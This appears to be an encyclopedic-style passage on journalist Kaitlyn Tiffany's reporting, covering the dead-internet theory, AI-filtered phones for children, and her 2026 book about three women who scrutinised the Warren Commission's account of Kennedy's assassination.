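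ChatGPT changed the argument more than any new evidence for a conspiracy did. The Week quotes Alex Hern of The Guardian, who thought in 2024 that the theory "wasn't wrong" but had come too early. He argued that the internet felt dead in 2021 because people had learned to please the algorithms and were acting like robots, whereas now "the robots are posting like people". If Hern is right, Tiffany's explanation was good for 2021 but has become less complete since. A reader who suspects that a bot wrote something is now more likely to be right.

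The Week also cites a Forbes writer who agreed that the internet had become boring and full of spam but thought influencers still led it, while bots mostly reposted and followed. This view fits Tiffany's account better than IlluminatiPirate's.

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that he had never taken the theory "that seriously", but that there now seemed to be a lot of accounts run by large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The complaint was odd coming from him, since OpenAI had done as much as any company to make such accounts cheap and convincing. A month later Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of the discussion site Reddit, told the podcast TBPN that "so much of the internet is now just dead". He blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop", slop being low-quality material that people churn out with AI.

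Both men were giving impressions, and neither suggested a plot. They know the business, but Ohanian is also an investor, and he went on to predict a new generation of "verifiably human" social media. He thought the best conversations had already moved to group chats.

His next project shows how hard that is. In January 2026, Ohanian and Kevin Rose reopened Digg, a link-sharing site that Rose had helped start in 2004. They closed it two months later, citing an "unprecedented bot problem" as one reason. Digg is only one site, but its closure is better evidence than either man's remarks, because bots there did real damage to a place meant for people without anyone having to plan the death of the internet.

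### AI in her reporting on platforms

It is hard to find articles by Tiffany specifically about generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request), chatbots or AI companions. AI mostly comes up in her reporting on the platforms and phones people already use, which doesn't amount to a position on AI risk or regulation. Her colleague Alex Reisner wrote The Atlantic's November 2025 investigation of Common Crawl, an organisation whose copies of web pages AI companies use for training, though one aggregator lists Tiffany as the author. The Atlantic has had a partnership with OpenAI since 2024.

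A few months after the dead-internet article, Tiffany published "I Made the World's Blandest Facebook Profile, Just to See What Happens", for which she set up a deliberately dull profile to find out what Facebook's recommendation algorithm would do with it. In the earlier article, she had wondered whether dull accounts belonged to real people.

In *Tab Clearing*, Joyner recommended the piece but said it didn't match his 15 years on Facebook. His feed was mostly posts from people he had chosen to follow, plus some music videos he liked. In his view, Tiffany "was feeding the algorithm junk and got junk in return".

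That is a reasonable objection if the test is supposed to show what Facebook is like for most people, because an old account gives the software years of friendships and choices to use, and hers had none. It is less damaging if the test is supposed to show what Facebook recommends to someone it has almost no information about, since a new account suits that purpose. A more serious problem is that she had only one profile and nothing to compare it with. One of Joyner's readers gave Facebook no job, school or interests, had liked almost no pages, and still had a feed much like his. But that reader had real friends on the site. A few more test profiles, some with friends and some without, would have shown how much having friends mattered.

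### Phones for children

In May 2025 The Atlantic published *Why Are There So Many ‘Alternative Devices’ All of a Sudden?*, a report on fairs where companies show parents restricted phones for their children. The article is probably Tiffany's, since it fits her beat, but a copy reposted elsewhere has no byline, so it is safer to credit the magazine's reporter. Fortune (2025) also covered the story and noted that simple phones were becoming popular with adults who wanted to use their smartphones less.

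Tiffany went to a fair that a parents' group called OK to Delay held at the public library in Westport, Connecticut. Becca Zipkin, who co-founded the local branch, said that children in the area usually got an iPhone when they finished elementary school, and the group wanted to change that. The fair had a Barbie flip phone and a retro landline, but most of the devices looked like ordinary smartphones. They had restricted app stores and far more parental controls than parents could have bought a few years earlier.

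Many of them also used AI to censor what reached the child. The software might blur a nude picture and alert a parent, or replace a friend's swear words with asterisks. Troomi, a Utah company, let parents set filters for profanity, violence and "suggestive" chat according to the child's age, and add their own forbidden words in case the AI missed something. Gabb, also from Utah, sold a phone that ended a video call if it detected nudity. A swimsuit or a poster of a shirtless man behind the caller could set it off. Gabb's music app, which used AI and human reviewers, had only some of Taylor Swift's songs.

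Bark, based in Atlanta, went further and sent parents alerts for 26 possible problems, including signs of depression. The reporter asked its chief commercial officer, Christian Brucculeri, about a child who jokes a hundred times a day about wanting to die. Brucculeri replied that a false alarm is better than a missed case. Bark also calls the police when a child threatens to hurt themselves or someone else, but he said a person checks those alerts first.

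It was a good question, because the harm from false alarms depends on how many there are. A parent who gets several a day may start to ignore them, or the child may stop telling friends anything by text. The companies' sales pitches don't help answer it, and the report gives no error rates for any of the filters. The report also has little about the child's friends, although their messages pass through the same software, and a parent can read every one if the child's phone is from the Texas company Pinwheel.

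Chatbots came up only in the rivalry between Pinwheel and Troomi, which each had one for children. Pinwheel argued that Troomi's bot, Troodi, was emotionally confusing for children because it took the form of a cartoon woman, and presented its own PinwheelGPT as more useful. Pinwheel may be right that a child could mistake the cartoon for a friend, but it was also selling a competing phone.

Tiffany was just as careful with a Pinwheel salesman who said the phone blocked Spotify because the app had "unlimited porn". He claimed that children put links to it in playlist descriptions. She didn't know whether this was true, but found that pornography had briefly appeared in a small number of Spotify search results the year before. Spotify declined to comment.

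Some parents thought it invasive to scan a child's texts for sadness or experimental swearing. Others liked having software do some of the monitoring, since Apple's own parental controls had led to constant arguments at home. Zipkin had heard a lot of bad things about AI but considered this a good use of it. Tiffany could see why a phone "without any of the bad stuff" would appeal to parents, but doubted that any filter could provide one.

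## Her 2026 book on the Kennedy assassination researchers

Crown published Tiffany's 512-page book *The Housewives Underground* on 23 June 2026. It is about Sylvia Meagher, Shirley Martin and Maggie Field, who spent years checking the US government's account of President John F. Kennedy's murder. As James DiEugenio writes in *An Open Letter to Ash Carter* (2026), the book "mounts no theory as to how or why Kennedy was killed." DiEugenio has written about the case for decades and is certain there was a plot, so he meant this partly as criticism.

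The title began as an insult in *The Scavengers and Critics of the Warren Report*, a hostile 1967 book by Richard Warren Lewis and Lawrence Schiller. Carter writes in *Those Who Know The Truth* that Tiffany reclaimed it as a term of endearment. It was never accurate, since Meagher, the book's main character, was a professional analyst with no children. The phrase "untold story" in the subtitle is also an exaggeration, because John Kelin's *Praise from a Future Generation* covered the same circle in 2007.

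The subject isn't such a big change for Tiffany, though she found these people in letters, diaries and memories rather than on Tumblr. While working on the book, she told Catucci that she appreciates it "when people pay ludicrously close attention to things that don't matter", referring to a fan who had spotted a blurred baseball logo in one of Taylor Swift's holiday photos. Meagher paid the same kind of attention to the Kennedy assassination, which mattered a great deal. Tiffany and Meagher were also both devoted to the New York Mets.

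### The report and its evidence

Kennedy was shot on 22 November 1963 while riding through Dallas in an open car. Two days later a nightclub owner, Jack Ruby, killed the suspect, Lee Harvey Oswald, on live television, so Oswald was never tried. President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission under Chief Justice Earl Warren to investigate. In September 1964 the Warren Commission concluded that Oswald had killed Kennedy and acted alone.

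The Warren Commission's report ran to 888 pages. Kennedys and King's *Air Mail Targets the JFK Case* (2026) points out that CBS and NBC broadcast programmes accepting the report on the day it came out. But the Commission didn't publish the 26 volumes of testimony and exhibits behind it until two months later. Few people other than the critics read them, and much of the critics' work consisted of comparing what witnesses had said with the report.

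### The three women

Meagher, who was from Brooklyn, worked for the World Health Organization, part of the United Nations. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee looked for communists among the UN's American staff, and the FBI opened an office in the building. Meagher refused to let anyone fingerprint or question her, according to DiEugenio's *Review of The Housewives Underground* (2026). Publishers Weekly's *The Housewives Underground* traces her distrust of the government to a summons before a loyalty board in those years. She hadn't voted for Kennedy and wasn't very impressed by him, which doesn't fit the theory, popular with reporters at the time, that the women had crushes on him.

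Meagher's great contribution was a subject index to the Commission's volumes. The existing index covered only names, so a reader could look up a witness but not a topic. She went through some 18,000 pages to make hers, and other critics could use it too. In 1967 she published *Accessories After the Fact*, a long comparison of the report with its own evidence. She worked on the case for 25 years in all.

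Martin lived in Hominy, Oklahoma, a town of about 3,000 people, where she had campaigned for Kennedy in 1960. She first drove the five hours to Dallas in January 1964, before the Commission had heard any witnesses, and made 12 trips in one year. She was homeschooling her four children, so they came along and helped with interviews. She timed how long Oswald would have needed to get from the building where he worked to his rented room. She also became close to his mother, Marguerite, and put her in touch with Mark Lane, a lawyer who became the best-known critic of the report.

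Field, a wealthy housewife in Beverly Hills, covered her walls with newspaper clippings. She raised money for new leads and showed people the Zapruder film, a bystander's home movie of the shooting, when most Americans had seen only still frames from it. She also planned a book called *The Evidence*, made of "panoplies", her name for pages on which she glued a statement from the report and testimony from the volumes that contradicted it. Random House paid her an advance and then dropped the book, saying it would cost too much to produce, which Field believed was a pretext.

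### One witness

Martin's best-known find concerned J. D. Tippit, a policeman shot dead in Dallas about 45 minutes after Kennedy. The report concluded that Oswald had killed him too.

Martin and her daughter Vickie talked to Acquilla Clemmons, who had seen the shooting or its immediate aftermath. DiEugenio (2026) recounts in *Did Shirley Martin Deserve This?* that Clemmons described two men, neither of whom looked like Oswald. The gunman was short and stocky, and the other man was tall, in a white shirt and khaki trousers. They were on opposite sides of the street and seemed to be communicating, but she couldn't say whether they were together. She also said that a man she took for a policeman had told her to keep quiet and warned that she might get hurt if she talked.

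Martin taped the conversation and sent Lane to Clemmons, and Lane persuaded her to repeat her account on film. The newspaper columnist Dorothy Kilgallen published an interview with Clemmons without naming her, and Martin thought the interview came from the tape. The Commission never called Clemmons to testify.

It should have, but Clemmons's account doesn't clear Oswald. Other witnesses identified him, and when the police arrested him he was carrying a revolver that firearms experts matched to cartridge cases from the scene. The second man could have been a bystander. If a policeman did threaten her, that would be more serious, but she wasn't certain who he was. Martin had found a real omission in the investigation, though correcting it might not have changed the result.

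### How the group worked, and how it ended

The critics found each other through letters, phone calls and *The Minority of One*, a small political magazine that printed articles on the case. In the autumn of 1965, 13 people crowded into Meagher's apartment to compare notes. Martin was good with witnesses and Meagher with documents. Field had photographs and clippings, and was good at organising events. In December 1964 she and another critic, Ray Marcus, put on a debate at Beverly Hills High School that drew 3,000 people.

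According to Penguin Random House's page for *The Housewives Underground* (2026), women outnumbered men two to one among the critics. The men were much more visible; Lane went on television and toured Europe. Publishers Weekly mentions the women's "shared frustration with male fellow skeptics".

Reporters and politicians called the critics "scavengers" and treated the women as eccentrics who had read too many murder mysteries. Bookreporter's review of *The Housewives Underground* praises Tiffany for showing how misogynistic this coverage was. It also notes that Field's views strained several of her friendships.

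The FBI put Martin under surveillance, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained of her "antagonistic" attitude. She was antagonistic, and more or less told his agents that they were amateurs, but she broke no law by being rude to them or by interviewing witnesses. Some of the FBI's information about her came from Ruth Paine, who had taken in Oswald's wife and sometimes called the FBI after Martin had visited. The Commission even questioned Paine about Martin.

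The group finally split over Jim Garrison, the district attorney of New Orleans, who seemed to be an ally. In 1967 he charged a local businessman, Clay Shaw, with conspiring to kill Kennedy. Some critics were delighted that a prosecutor had at last taken up the case, but Meagher was appalled. She thought Garrison had targeted Shaw for being gay, and in a letter to Shaw she compared his innocence to Oswald's. A friend of hers told DiEugenio that she gave money to Shaw's defence. A jury acquitted Shaw in 1969, but by then the quarrel had ended many of the group's friendships.

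Meagher had spent years objecting to officials who decided a man was guilty and then looked for evidence, and she objected to Garrison for the same reason.

### Doubt and conspiracy theory

Tiffany distinguishes doubting the Commission from believing wild stories about the murder. According to DiEugenio's review, she told Publishers Weekly that Meagher was not tempted by wild conspiracy theories. The abstract of Emily Colucci's April 2026 interview with her for the magazine similarly describes some of the critics as avoiding conspiracy theories, and their work as a form of "active engagement in democratic participation".

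DiEugenio replies that Meagher did believe in a plot, and he has good evidence. *Accessories After the Fact* has a chapter of almost forty pages called "No Conspiracy?", which ends with a section titled "The Proof of the Plot". In it Meagher considers whether someone impersonated Oswald before the murder. Her friend Cyril Wecht, a pathologist, wrote that she suspected a group of Cuban exiles and thought the government capable of altering the autopsy X-rays. DiEugenio says Tiffany ignores nearly all of this.

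If he is right about that, the omission is serious. Tiffany could still argue that none of it was "wild", since Meagher tied her suspicions to testimony and turned against Garrison when his case looked bad. But readers can't judge where Meagher drew the line without seeing how far her own suspicions went.

Martin is a harder case. She once told Paine that Paine, like Martin herself, had originally thought Oswald innocent. When Paine raised her voice and shook with anger, Martin decided that this was part of an act. It's hard to see what Paine could have done that Martin would have accepted as sincere. The One Direction fans in Tiffany's earlier book reasoned the same way, taking every denial of a secret romance as further proof of it. Yet Martin also found Clemmons, so sorting people into sensible doubters and conspiracy theorists doesn't work very well. It makes more sense to ask, for each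 claim, what would have changed the person's mind.

### Did they debunk the Warren Report?

Penguin Random House calls the researchers "the women who debunked the Warren Report". The description is accurate if it refers to the report's reputation for thoroughness. In 1976 a Senate committee found that the CIA had never told the Warren Commission about its plots to kill the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, which were relevant to a search for people with a motive. Three years later the House Select Committee on Assassinations found that the Commission had not adequately investigated the possibility of a conspiracy.

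Its main conclusion has held up much better. The House committee found that Oswald fired the shots that killed Kennedy. It also found that a second gunman had probably fired and missed, which is why it thought there was probably a conspiracy. An AARP article on a Kennedy podcast incorrectly says the committee decided that unknown gunmen "probably" killed the president.

The evidence for that second gunman was a police radio recording that seemed to contain an extra shot. Steve Barber, an amateur, listened to a copy and noticed a voice that placed the supposed shots about a minute after the assassination. In 1982 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences agreed with him, so an amateur had badly damaged the best official evidence for a plot. Josiah Thompson, one of the early critics, still disputes Barber's work.

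The critics' strongest argument was about timing. In the Zapruder film, Kennedy and Texas governor John Connally, who was sitting in front of him, seem to react to being hit too soon after each other for Oswald's rifle to have fired twice. So either there was a second gunman or one bullet went through both men. The Commission concluded that it was a single bullet. Vincent Salandria, a Philadelphia lawyer, attacked that theory in a legal newspaper in November 1964, and Connally himself never accepted it. But the House committee re-examined the theory and endorsed it.

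Defenders of the lone-gunman finding haven't softened much. American Heritage's *Conspiracy Theory* (2026) calls the Kennedy plot the most overrated conspiracy theory. Murray's *JFK Assassination Files* (2026) is more balanced, arguing that six million pages of records still point to Oswald but also expose government secrecy and failures.

The argument over the assassination was back in the news five months after the book came out. A new House report accused the CIA of a decades-long cover-up, according to the summary of a Guardian article shared by Corky in *CIA Covered Up Oswald Files in JFK Assassination Case* (2026). On 1 December, Representative Anna Paulina Luna claimed there had been multiple shooters, TMZ reported in *Rep. Anna Paulina Luna Breathes New Life Into JFK Assassination Conspiracies* (2026). A cover-up would not be evidence of multiple shooters, since the CIA could have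 hidden what it knew about Oswald simply to avoid embarrassment.

"Debunked" is too strong. The women showed that the Commission had done a worse job than it claimed, a real achievement for people with no staff and no access to secret files, but not that it had blamed the wrong man. In her subtitle, Tiffany credits them with making the assassination "our most enduring mystery", which is more accurate.

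### Reviews

Publishers Weekly gave the book a starred review and called it a "superb history". Bookreporter praised it for being as much about the women's relationships as their investigation. BookBrowse's page for *The Housewives Underground* (2026) collects advance praise from other authors, including Garrett Graff, who has written a history of Watergate, though publishers print only favorable advance blurbs.

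Ash Carter, who reviewed the book for the online magazine Air Mail, thought it was the first on these researchers without an agenda. He admired how Tiffany sympathised with them "without becoming one herself". He himself thinks they did far more harm than good, despite a few successes. He also thinks Tiffany undersells her subject, since in his view the researchers changed history as much as Oswald did. He compares them to the One Direction fans who believed in the secret romance. Both groups pored over film for clues, but the researchers were studying a real murder on which the government was withholding records, while the fans had invented their mystery.

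In his Air Mail review, Carter blames the critics for preparing the way for vaccine opponents and people who think the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. Kennedys and King, the website that publishes DiEugenio, answers that such suspicions predate the critics, citing a 1944 pamphlet that accused Franklin Roosevelt of provoking the attack on Pearl Harbor. That is a fair reply to the claim that the critics started such suspicions, though they could still have made them more popular.

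Jessica Winter made a related argument about Martin in The New Yorker in August 2026. DiEugenio, who hated the piece, quotes her as saying that people turn to conspiracy theories to "make sense of an unstable reality" and to belong to a group. Even by his account, she accepted that the Commission had reached its conclusion in advance and that officials had mishandled evidence. Her explanation may fit Martin, but someone who starts investigating out of loneliness or grief can still be right about what she finds.

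DiEugenio calls the book "a decidedly mixed bag" in his review. He enjoyed Martin's confrontation with Paine, and agrees that *Accessories After the Fact* was the best early attack on the report. But he thinks Tiffany turns Meagher into a heroine and gives too little credit to the men, especially Lane and Salandria. Much of the rest of the review defends Garrison, whose case DiEugenio has championed in his own book, so readers who don't share his faith in Garrison can discount that part.

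DiEugenio's best complaint is that the book ends with Meagher's death, as a kind of requiem for the movement. He points out that Oliver Stone then turned Garrison's memoir, which Meagher had criticised in draft for a publisher, into the 1991 film *JFK*. The film drew thousands of new people to the subject and led to a review board that released two million pages of records. Ending with her death would be reasonable in a biography of Meagher, but this book is about how the assassination became an enduring mystery, and it needed at least a few pages on why the mystery endured.
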